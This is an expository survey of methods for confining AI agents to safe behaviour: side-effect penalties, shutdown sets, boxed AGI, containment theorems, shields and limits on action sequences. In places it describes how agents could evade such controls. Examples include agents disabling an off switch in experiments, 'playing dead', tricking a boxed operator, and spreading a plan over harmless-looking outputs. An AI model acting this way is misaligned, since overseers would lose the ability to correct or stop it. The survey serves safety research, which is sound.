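The specification for the water tank is simply to keep the level between 1 and 99 litres. Nobody has written one that short for a robot that cleans houses or a program that runs a business, because either could do damage in thousands of unrelated ways. Confining such agents saves their designers work only if the safe set is easier to describe than the goal.

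### The safe set and the goal as things to specify

A safe set is probably easier to specify than a goal. An agent that maximises a goal will look for whatever outcome ranks highest, including any that the designers ranked too high by mistake. To specify a safe set, the designers only have to divide states into two groups, and they can put every doubtful case in the unsafe group. If they confine a warehouse robot to four aisles when the fifth was also safe, the robot fetches fewer parcels but does no harm, as long as they then compute the safe region correctly and it still contains the robot's starting state.

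Some safe states are also easy to name, above all "switched off". In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (2024), Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna model shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave, and let the designers choose the set. It could contain the states in which the agent has shut down within five minutes, or those in which it has shut down without first copying itself elsewhere, though they concede that this last condition may be hard to define. They also describe an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state changes their mathematical model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet an agent that previously shut down promptly may then never shut down.

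The first objection to labeling states as safe or unsafe is that some harms are delayed or indirect. Suppose a cleaning robot pours solvent down the drain. The kitchen is spotless and nothing in the house is broken, but a week later the fish in the river die. To label "solvent in the drain" as unsafe, the designers have to know where the drain leads and care about fish. So they need the values they left out of the goal "clean the kitchen" in order to define harm.

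Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised this objection in a comment on TurnTrout's 2018 post *Worrying about the Vase*. An agent told to make money must affect the world in many ways, some acceptable and some not. It may exploit certain quirks of the stock market, for instance, but may not hack a bank. To tell these apart, the agent would need a detailed model of its user's values. With such a model, it could pursue the goal safely without a separate method for avoiding side effects. TurnTrout replied that designers may not know whether an agent has learned the right values, so a limit on its effects is worth having as a backup.

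### Listing the changes an agent may make

Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed *whitelisting* in a post. The designers list a few kinds of change that the agent may cause, and penalise all the others. The agent divides what it observes into objects and keeps a probability for each thing an object might be. Suppose it first gives an object a 95 per cent chance of being a vase and a 5 per cent chance of being a heap of shards, and later gives it a 5 per cent chance of being a vase and a 95 per cent chance of being shards. Then 90 percentage points have moved from "vase" to "shards", and the agent receives a penalty in proportion unless that change is on the list. The designers can build the list from videos of acceptable behaviour, so they don't have to think of vases in particular.

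TurnTrout tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where an agent earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With moderate noise in its sensors, the whitelisting agent broke none. It could recognise every object in these worlds, and TurnTrout doubted that the method would work for much more capable agents.

Turner also claimed that the whitelist is closed under transitivity, meaning that if it allows a change from a to b and one from b to c, it also allows a change from a to c. A reader objected that this is true only if the agent can go through b. If the list allows red tiles to become blue and blue tiles to become yellow, an agent without blue paint cannot turn a red tile yellow without a penalty. The reader suggested adding every such direct change to the list, which a computer can do quickly. Turner agreed that a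 direct change might be penalized more in practice, but said that his point was about preferences, and that anyone who accepts both steps should not object when a turns into c over time.

That principle fails when the harm depends on what the object originally was. A builder may want a robot to cut holes in sound walls for pipes and to clear away walls that already have holes. With both entries on the list, the robot can demolish any wall in the house by cutting a hole in it and then clearing it away. Leaving "sound wall to rubble" off the list does not prevent this, because neither step is penalized. The builder has to give up one of the entries or have the list record what each object used to be, just as the water tank's state has to record when the valve last switched.

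A list learned from examples has the opposite problem, because it will be too short unless the agent generalises. An agent that has watched people paint a few tiles should infer that it may paint others in other colours. But an agent that controls traffic lights should not infer from examples of lights changing from red to green that it may change them from green to red in the same way. Turner saw no reason to expect an agent to generalise correctly in both cases.

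Other effects never show up as a change in what an object is. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive erases the data, but the agent still sees a hard drive, so it receives no penalty. An agent that must not break up a floor may start to treat the floor as many separate tiles, and then removing them no longer counts as a change. An agent can also avoid the penalty by acting so slowly that the change looks like noise in its sensors.

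TurnTrout's account of *clinginess* undermines his claim that an incomplete whitelist makes the agent miss opportunities but does not make it unsafe. The agent receives a penalty for unlisted changes no matter who causes them, so it has a reason to stop other people from causing them. If the designers forget to list "food to eaten food", the agent has a reason to stop people from eating. In the discussion, he gave a more serious example, in which an agent that cures people of cancer might then put them in stasis to prevent them from breaking things later.

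In a comment on the post, the researcher Abram Demski argued that delayed effects create a dilemma. If the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent has no reason to keep the vases from falling over after it has finished. If the penalty covers long-term effects, the agent may try to prevent any change or undo its own success, for example by curing a patient and then killing him.

Whitelisting penalizes unlisted effects but does not restrict the agent's actions, so an agent with enough to gain will accept the penalty and break the vase. Zhang and colleagues published a stricter method in the same year, in which the agent may change the listed features of its environment but must ask a person before changing any others. Turner objected that such an agent would do anything to avoid an unlisted effect, and that the method requires someone to list the possible effects.

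### Penalising lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to do without a list. They considered a strict rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state, as in the work on safe exploration, but decided that it was too rigid. An agent under this rule could never make an omelette, however much anyone wanted one, because it could not put the eggs back together. They chose a penalty instead, so that at each step the agent receives

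r(s, a) − β · d(s₁; s₁′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s₁ is the state that the action led to, and s₁′ is a *baseline*, the state used for comparison. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

For d they proposed *relative reachability*, the average loss of access to states. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get there, and somewhere in between if the trip is long or uncertain. With |S| for the number of states,

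d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y. The maximum ensures that the agent pays for losing access to states but not for gaining it.

Suppose a robot can stand in three places in a room with two vases, each whole or broken. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 states, and if the length of a trip does not matter, the robot can reach all of them while both vases are whole. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only six, so d = 6/12 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach three and d = 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the robot has no reason to spare the other. Relative reachability also penalizes breaking the second vase, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the reason to spare the rest fades quickly. In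 a room with a hundred vases, breaking ten gives a penalty of 0.999.

A penalty of this kind discourages an action without forbidding it. With β = 10, the robot loses 5 points for breaking the first vase, so it will break the vase if the short route gains it 6 points but go around if the route gains it only 2. Designers could turn the penalty into a restriction by forbidding every action whose penalty exceeds some limit, but this would again prevent the robot from making an omelette unless they set the limit high enough to allow breaking eggs.

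The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer while the agent walks to a goal. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the last, the agent has to push a box out of its way without getting the box stuck in a corner. The table shows how agents behaved with relative reachability when the measure also accounted for the length of trips.

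| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | takes the sushi away from the customer | rescues the vase | avoids the corner |
| The state if the agent had never acted | leaves the sushi alone | rescues the vase, then puts it back on the belt | avoids the corner |
| The state if the agent had skipped its last action | leaves the sushi alone | rescues the vase | avoids the corner |

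If the penalty measures change from the starting state, eaten sushi counts as a loss, so the agent prevents the customer from eating it. Measuring change from a world in which the agent never acted makes a rescued vase count as a deviation, so the agent collects its reward and then lets the vase break. Comparing only the last action with doing nothing avoids both problems but misses delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The penalty therefore has to compare two predicted futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting after its action and the other starting after it skipped the action.

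These results come from simple worlds and depend on help that a real designer would lack. The experimenters gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. They also tried eight values of β for each penalty in each world and kept the one that led to the highest score on the designers' true preferences. The agent never observed this score, and a designer would have to know already which effects are harmful in order to compute it.

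Even "do nothing" is sometimes a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it applies only to driving. They also suggest giving more weight to the states people value most and learning the weights from human feedback. That would make the measure more useful, but it would also make it depend on human values again, which it was meant to avoid.

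Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli replaced access to states with the ability to pursue other goals, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their agent has a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals that it never pursues. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could collect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for a is based on the sum of

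|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

over all the auxiliary goals. If an action reduces what the agent could achieve under one goal from 10 to 4 and leaves nine other goals unaffected, the average change is 0.6. Gains count as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power that its task does not require.

Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also reports the surprising result that the auxiliary goals can be random. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals often stays able to pursue the one its designers should have given it, so they can still correct their mistake. But this protects what the agent could do later, which is different from what people care about. If the robot's model of the world leaves out everything past the drain, pouring solvent down it leaves all the robot's options intact.

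Whether a penalty counts gains as well as losses also affects whether an agent disables its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested this using the world without the agent's actions as the baseline. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, whether the penalty measured reachability or attainable utility, because staying on gave them more options than the baseline and the penalty ignored gains. Agents penalized for any difference from the baseline left the switch alone, but they are also penalized for changes that people would welcome.

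*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent is running. The method guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This guarantee is weaker than confinement, which rules those outcomes out, and someone still has to say which outcomes are undesirable.

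### Removing the reason to affect the world

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an agent that needs neither a list of safe states nor a measure of side effects. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode and gives any remaining steps a reward of 0. The agent tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then the rewards are fixed, so nothing the agent causes outside can increase them.

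The argument works only if the agent believes that outside events cannot affect its reward. It might instead believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into getting someone to change that number after the operator has left the room. Both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

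Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens has to keep track only of the room. They prove that, as they make this preference stronger, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually plan only with models in which outside events do not affect its reward. Their proofs, including one that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, rest on these assumptions:

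- The models that the agent considers include the true one, and the policies it considers for the mentor include the mentor's actual policy. To satisfy this, the agent has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, so nobody can build it as described.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events do affect the reward needs more memory than the true model. The evidence for this is indirect: among the better programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.
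- Nobody tampers with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

The theorem concerns the long run. For the period before that, the paper offers only an informal argument that the agent will soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens. The agent also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover a bad answer and try again. But if the answer is a treatment for cancer, patients may be harmed before anyone discovers the problem. The operator therefore still has to judge which effects are harmful when deciding which answers are safe to use outside the room.

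### Why no algorithm can check every program for harm

Even with a perfect definition of harm, someone would still have to check whether an agent will cause it. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) could always tell, in finite time, whether program R would harm people when run on input D. The proof then goes as follows:

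1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, carries out a command that harms people.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes.

No algorithm can do that for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist. Harrison and colleagues' proof about access rights relies on the same fact.

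To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, and that its instructions include at least one that harms people. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. Since no algorithm can always distinguish these cases, they conclude that containment cannot be computed.

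The theorem depends largely on the words "and allows it otherwise", which require the guard to allow every harmless program. A guard that blocks every program lets no harm through. A more useful guard could allow only the programs it can prove harmless, and its only mistakes would be to block some harmless ones. The theorem rules out a guard that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. In the 2016 version of the paper, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In 2021 they called *total* containment impossible and added that approximate methods would always have some rate of error. The proof does not rule out a guard whose only errors are blocking harmless programs.

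### Programs built to be checkable

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to check particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have verified far larger programs, including an operating system.

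Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They accept that people can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that an AI could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs, because those tasks are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could in principle run any program too, but has reasons for choosing which ones to run. The two sides disagree about how much generality useful work requires, and neither proves its case. CSER concedes that a program can be checkable in principle and still too complex for anyone to predict what it will do.

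In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) describe a class of programs to which the theorem does not apply. They assume a *judge function* that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. No algorithm can determine for every program whether all its outputs would pass. But an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has L bits, one can run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and submit each output to the judge. The problem is therefore decidable for such networks, though this check is rarely practical. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs.

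The practical suggestion is essentially a post-posed shield: a judge checks each output, and the system replaces any the judge rejects. This works for any program that is certain to stop, as long as every input has an acceptable output. "Don't know" may always be acceptable from a program that labels pictures, but a program that drives a car has no such answer.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee that a system will stop makes only that fixed system checkable, and an agent that rewrites its own code keeps becoming a different system. His preprint uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. He also argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive an agent's next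 change to itself.

These results again cover all possible systems and all possible changes. Designers can allow an agent only changes that provably preserve the property, much as Melo and colleagues propose building systems from components and operations already proved safe. A filter that the agent cannot alter also works the same way whichever version of the agent produced an output, and a timer can cut off any version that fails to stop. Gumbau Mezquita accepts shielding as a form of containment but considers it a sacrifice, because every such method gives up some generality, speed or exactness.

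Everyone in this dispute assumes that a definition of harm is available. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harm is a single command that a program either reaches or does not. Melo and colleagues write that the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the judge function, and later proposals to combine world models with proof certificates also need a definition of harm. For example, a judge can block a robot's command to pour solvent down the drain only if someone has already included polluting the river in that definition.

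## 2017 to 2026: Controllers and outputs arranged as trees

Engineers can make a controller easier to check by arranging it as a tree, which shows which part acts in which situation. Behaviour trees and decision trees represent the program that picks the agent's next action, whereas the trees that computer scientists use to define safety properties contain everything an agent might do over time.

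### Behaviour trees

Game developers invented behaviour trees to control their characters, and roboticists later adopted them. Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren began to analyse the trees' safety mathematically in 2014. Ögren explains in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) that behaviour trees handle complexity through modularity, hierarchy and feedback.

At every moment, each part of the tree has one of three results: success, failure or running. The part that opens a door has succeeded if the door is open, even if it was open already. It has failed if the door is locked or out of reach, and otherwise it is still running. Two kinds of node combine such parts:

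- A *sequence* runs its first part until that succeeds, then its second, and so on. It succeeds only if all its parts do.
- A *fallback* runs its first part and turns to the next only if the first fails. It fails only if all its parts do.

The robot re-evaluates the tree from the root at every moment, so if the door blows shut while the robot is on its way through, it goes back to opening the door. Exactly one leaf is in control in each state, so the leaves partition the state space.

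The designer protects a task by putting a safety controller before it in a sequence. The task can then run only in states where the safety controller has succeeded. A safety controller protects only the tasks in its own branch, so one at the front of the whole tree protects every task.

Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, use such a guard to make room for a neural network that nobody has verified. Their sequence has three parts:

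1. A safety controller, which succeeds when the system is far enough from the unsafe region.
2. A fallback that first checks whether the network has used up its budget of time or energy, and runs the network if it has not.
3. A conventional controller that provably reaches the goal.

The network is in control as long as the system is safe and the budget lasts. If the system gets too close to the unsafe region, the safety controller takes over until the system is far enough away again. Once the budget has run out, the check in the second part succeeds, and the sequence moves on to the conventional controller, which finishes the task. The proof that the system stays safe and reaches its goal does not depend on how good the network is.

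It does require the safety controller to bring the system from every state outside the unsafe region back to a state that counts as successful, within a limited time and without entering the unsafe region. The conventional controller must have a region that it never leaves and from which it always reaches the goal within a limited time. If the network makes no progress, the budget must eventually run out.

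Given the requirement on the safety controller, the "unsafe region" has to include the doomed states, because no safety controller can rescue the system from them. The designer therefore has to work out the safe region, or a smaller region that the safety controller can handle, before drawing the tree.

The designer must also decide when the safety controller should give up control. In the simplest version of the theorem, it does so exactly where the system has reached the goal or the conventional controller is sure to get it there. Sprague and Ögren concede that this may be hard to achieve and verify. Their second version uses two boundaries, one inside that region and one around it. The safety controller takes over when the system crosses the outer boundary and keeps control until the system is back inside the inner one. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21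 works the same way.

Their example is a cart that has to swing up and balance a pole on a track of limited length. The guard has to take over from the network while the cart can still brake in time. Suppose the track extends 8 metres to each side of the centre and the cart can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s². If it starts at rest in the centre and accelerates fully, it is moving at 4 m/s after 4 metres and needs the other 4 metres to stop. A guard that takes over beyond 4 metres or above 4 m/s can therefore always keep the cart on the track. The 4-metre limit is not enough without the speed limit, because a cart that starts at rest 4 metres left of the centre can be moving at 5.7 m/s when it is 4 metres right of it, and then it needs 8 metres to stop but has only 4.

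This is essentially the Simplex architecture with an added guarantee that the machine completes its task. Engineers can also use the software tool *BehaVerify* (2026) to verify finished behaviour trees, including those with neural networks in their leaves.

### Decision trees with one action per box

A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one variable with a number. For a car, the tests might be whether the distance is at most 40 metres and then whether the speed is at most 10 m/s. The states that lead to the same leaf form a rectangular box, and the policy assigns the same action to every state in it.

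Researchers often train a small decision tree to imitate a neural network, because people can read the tree. The imitation comes with no safety guarantee, so someone has to check the result. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, presented the first algorithm that does this directly for systems that move continuously, at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. It works as follows:

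1. Start with the set of all possible starting states.
2. Pass the set down the tree. If it lies on both sides of a test such as x ≤ 3, split it there.
3. For each piece, compute a set that contains every state the system can pass through under that leaf's action before the next decision.
4. Check that none of these states is forbidden, then repeat from step 2 with the states the system can be in at the next decision.

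The computed sets may be too large but never too small, so a policy that passes the check is safe within the model, but a safe policy may fail it. Covering the time between decisions matters because a drone can leave its corridor and return before the next decision. If a round finds no new states, the result holds forever. Schilling and colleagues used this to prove that one of their policies keeps a pole balanced indefinitely.

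This algorithm works forwards from one fixed policy, so it can show that the policy is safe without computing the safe region. Control theorists' deletion algorithm computes that region by working backwards to find every state in which *some* policy can stay safe.

Each round may split a set into as many pieces as the tree has leaves. The largest tree tested, which flies a simulated quadrotor, has 177 nodes, including 89 leaves. Over 30 decisions, that could produce about 10⁵⁸ pieces. In practice a set usually falls within a single leaf, and a laptop finished the check in either 84 seconds or 6.5 minutes (the paper gives both figures). Earlier researchers had verified the neural network that this tree imitates, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes.

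The other trees had between five and nine nodes and controlled simple textbook systems. A preliminary attempt failed to verify a policy for a pole that starts hanging down. Schilling and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide for every decision tree whether it keeps a system safe over unlimited time, even when the action alone determines how the state changes.

### Repairing unsafe decisions

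When a policy fails a safety check, its designers have to find the decision responsible, which may come long before the accident. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) defines a *fault* as a decision in the safe region with at least one possible outcome outside it. If a safe policy exists, every unsafe run contains a fault.

Their policies are ensembles of 20 decision trees. Each tree gives every action a score, and the policy takes the available action with the highest total. To debug a policy, they simulate runs that are likely to end badly, repair the faults they find, and repeat. When they find no new faults, they use a verification program to try to prove the policy safe.

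The repair changes the scores in the leaves as little as possible while ensuring that the faulty action no longer has the highest total. If "accelerate" has a total of 7 and "brake" has 6 in a faulty state, raising the score for "brake" by slightly more than 1 in one leaf is enough. Other states share that leaf, so the change may also correct faults that the search has missed. If two states share all their leaves but need opposite corrections, the program adds a tree that separates them.

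A repaired policy always takes a different action in the faulty state, but that action may also be a fault, which later rounds have to catch. If there are finitely many states, unlimited computing resources and at least one safe policy, the process provably ends with a safe policy.

Cascioli and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems, checking each policy from up to 10,000 starting states. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

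| Problem | Unsafe starts, before | Unsafe starts, after | Runs reaching the goal, before | Runs reaching the goal, after | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus logistics, 5 jigs | 100 | 0 | 69.4 | 100 | yes |
| Following a car | 22.4 | 0 | 77.6 | 100 | no |
| Truck on a two-way icy road, smaller version | 100 | 0 | 17.2 | 13.8 | yes |
| Truck on a one-way icy road with parking, larger version | 99.9 | 21.1 | 46.2 | 46.2 | no |
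| Stacking eight blocks, harder version | 1.3 | 0 | 91.8 | 37.3 | no |

The verification program proved that six of the 21 policies in the main results were safe. Twelve other policies became safer, but the program ran out of time or memory before it could prove anything about them. A result of 0 per cent without a proof means only that the tests found no unsafe start.

Cascioli and colleagues write that making the policies safe reduced performance only in stacking blocks, where the repaired policies got stuck in loops. But their figures also show a smaller loss on the two-way icy road. To find out whether the repairs generalise, they compared them with a method that blocks only the exact faults already found. In the Airbus problem with 5 jigs, that method left the policy unsafe from every start state, even after blocking 2,574 faults.

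Writing a whole shield as a decision tree is harder, because a shield allows several actions in most states and the tree has to reproduce every combination of allowed actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses several small trees to explain a shield's decisions to people. The top tree sorts states into those where every action is acceptable, those where only some are, those where every action is too risky, and those where disaster has already happened.

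In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The top tree shows that only some actions are acceptable between 3 and 10 metres from an obstacle. A second tree shows that below 5 metres the vehicle may only brake. If the operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed, a third tree shows that it would move to position 5 and from there hit the obstacle within two steps, even if it braked. These explanations are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

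### Listing every possible output

An agent that emits b bits at each of T steps can produce only finitely many output sequences, namely 2^(bT). Someone who could label each sequence safe or unsafe could, in principle, confine the agent completely.

The environment also moves, so a safe label on one sequence isn't enough. Suppose an agent emits one bit, the environment replies A or B, and the agent emits a second bit. The eight leaves of this tree have the following labels:

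| First bit | Reply | Second bit 0 | Second bit 1 | Can the agent still stay safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | safe | unsafe | yes, by emitting 0 |
| 0 | B | unsafe | unsafe | no |
| 1 | A | unsafe | safe | yes, by emitting 1 |
| 1 | B | safe | safe | yes |

The deletion algorithm's test is applied from the leaves back to the root to label the rest of the tree. A point where the agent chooses is safe if at least one option is safe, while a point where the environment replies is safe only if every possible reply is safe. A first bit of 0 is unsafe because the environment may reply B. The filter must therefore block it, even though the sequence 0, A, 0 would have been harmless. The filter permits a first bit of 1, and if the environment replies A, it then permits only another 1.

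This procedure is exact, but the tree soon becomes too big to search. A computer that checks 10¹⁸ sequences a second needs about a second to look 60 bits ahead and about 40,000 years to look 100 bits ahead. At eight bits per character, 60 bits is about seven letters. If the environment replies with one bit after each bit the agent emits, the same computer can look only 30 steps ahead in a second. Making the agent emit one bit at a time gives the filter more chances to intervene but doesn't extend how far ahead it can search, because the number of sequences depends only on the total number of bits.

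Some advocates of containment believe enumeration could still hold a superintelligent machine. They would slow the machine down greatly and have a weaker but far faster system examine each output before it takes effect. They argue that a superintelligence can find the best option sooner but can't choose one that isn't on the list. They add that known physics allows only finitely many kinds of route to a catastrophe, and that a goal such as killing everyone divides the states of the world into only two classes.

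Critics reply that the machine could spread a plan over far more than 60 bits, in pieces that look harmless. The last piece might trigger something instantaneous, such as a missile launch, and its meaning might depend on earlier outputs too complicated for the weaker system to understand. Advocates answer that the weaker system judges each piece together with everything before it, and can step in once the remaining possibilities look dangerous. This works if the plan's purpose becomes clear early enough.

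The finiteness argument proves little about what is feasible to compute. Having few classes of outcome does not reduce the number of sequences that lead to them. Chess has only three possible results, for example, but no computer can list all the games. Someone also has to label the outcomes, which is hard for real-world effects.

### Limits on how long an agent acts alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) of IBM Research proposes restricting sequences of actions without checking every one. He is concerned with catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Existing rules often depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold doesn't account for what an agent gains by reasoning for longer after training.

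Most work on safe agents judges an action by the state in which the agent takes it. Osogami considers this impractical for agents in the open world, because nobody can observe the whole state or say which features of it would warn of a global catastrophe. Actions are easier to handle, since developers decide which ones an agent has and the agent can record those it takes. Developers can leave out any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so the remaining danger comes from combinations of actions.

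His simplest rule limits how many actions an agent may take in a row. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take up to T. An agent must then either stop or continue under a person's careful supervision. Regulators might count only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and ignore the individual words an agent produces while reasoning. They could also compare the content of a new sequence with that of sequences already known to be safe.

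If one agent passes its results to another, counting each agent's actions separately would miss their joint effect. Osogami therefore counts the actions in the whole tree or graph that connects the agents. He has no solution for agents that happen to work towards the same goal without communicating.

The step from T − 1 to T resembles the way exploring robots extend a known safe set, but it is less well justified. Those robots rely on an explicit limit on how quickly the ground can change. There is no similar limit on how much harm one more action can do, and the car at the cliff shows that a sequence can look harmless until its last step. Developers can also test only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, since 20 available actions give about 10 trillion sequences of length ten.

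Ignoring the state also has a drawback, because the same ten commands that tidy a test folder can erase a hospital's records if the agent runs them elsewhere. Osogami's rule requires a sequence to be acceptable from every starting state that normally occurs, which he admits may look overly conservative. He presents the limit as a baseline for further research and one part of a wider set of rules.

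### Splitting a forbidden act into permitted steps

Critics of restrictions on actions often object that an agent can split a forbidden act into permitted steps. For example, if a company forbids its purchasing agent to spend more than 100 dollars at a time, the agent can still spend 900 dollars by making ten purchases of 90 dollars each.

The objection is correct about this rule, because the rule applies to each purchase separately. If the company wants to limit total spending, the state has to include the running total. The agent may then spend p dollars only if the total so far plus p is at most 100. After a first purchase of 90 dollars, it can spend at most 10 more, whether in one purchase or several. Since it can always buy nothing, it always has a permitted action.

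The total must cover everything that counts as spending. If the limit is 100 dollars, two agents with separate totals can spend 200 dollars between them. Even with a shared total, two purchases of 60 dollars can both go through if the system checks both before recording either. The check must also count payments the agent has committed to. If an agent has spent 95 dollars and signs up for a subscription at 3 dollars a month that it can't cancel, it enters a doomed state, because it will break the limit in the second month whatever it does.

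Spending is easy to track because the state only has to include one number about the past, the total spent so far. When the harm is not a sum, the state may have to include much more about the past.

Suppose an agent answers questions about a company that is secretly planning to buy a rival. The agent may reveal the rival's industry, home city or approximate size, but all three together identify the rival. The record now must show which facts each person has learned. With 20 such facts, there are about a million possible combinations for each person. People can also pool what they know or learn some of the facts elsewhere, so the agent's actions alone no longer determine the state.

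Somebody must also know which combinations are harmful. An agent that orders medicines for a patient may order two that are each safe alone but dangerous together. To prevent this, it needs a list of dangerous combinations and a record of everything the patient is taking, including medicines that other people ordered. For 1,000 medicines, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three to consider. The agent can still order any dangerous combination that is missing from the list.

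Osogami's limit on length applies even when nobody can write such a list. It is also a running total, in which every action counts as one. A limit of 50 actions prevents an agent from splitting an act into 60 steps, but not from ordering two medicines that are dangerous together.

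## 2019 to 2026: Shields built from uncertain models

The deletion algorithm treats unlikely disasters the same as likely ones, so a robot that slips once in a million steps beside a staircase has no safe region. The algorithm also works only if the model is correct and the agent's current state is known. From 2019 onwards, researchers developed shields that avoid one or more of these limitations.

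### The least risk after each action

Probabilistic shields give each state a number instead of calling it safe or doomed. Let β(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching disaster from state s, which an agent achieves by doing nothing except avoiding disaster. In a disaster state β is 1. Everywhere else,

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The risk of a particular action is the same sum without the minimum.

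Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a yard. It has a 90 per cent chance of finding a clear path, where it can avoid all risk. Otherwise it ends up on an icy ramp, where even the most careful robot falls 20 per cent of the time. The risk of entering the yard is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen and colleagues (2020) compute these risks in advance and remove the actions that are too risky compared with the safest one in the same state. Their shield always leaves the agent at least one action, but even the safest action may be dangerous. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out that this method has no formal guarantee and can break a safety limit in practice.

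A fixed threshold, by contrast, can rule out every action in some states, leaving the agent stuck. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield with this problem, which removes every action whose risk exceeds the same limit λ in every state.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the run

If each step has a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster, the risk over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The table shows how quickly small risks add up.

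| Risk per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

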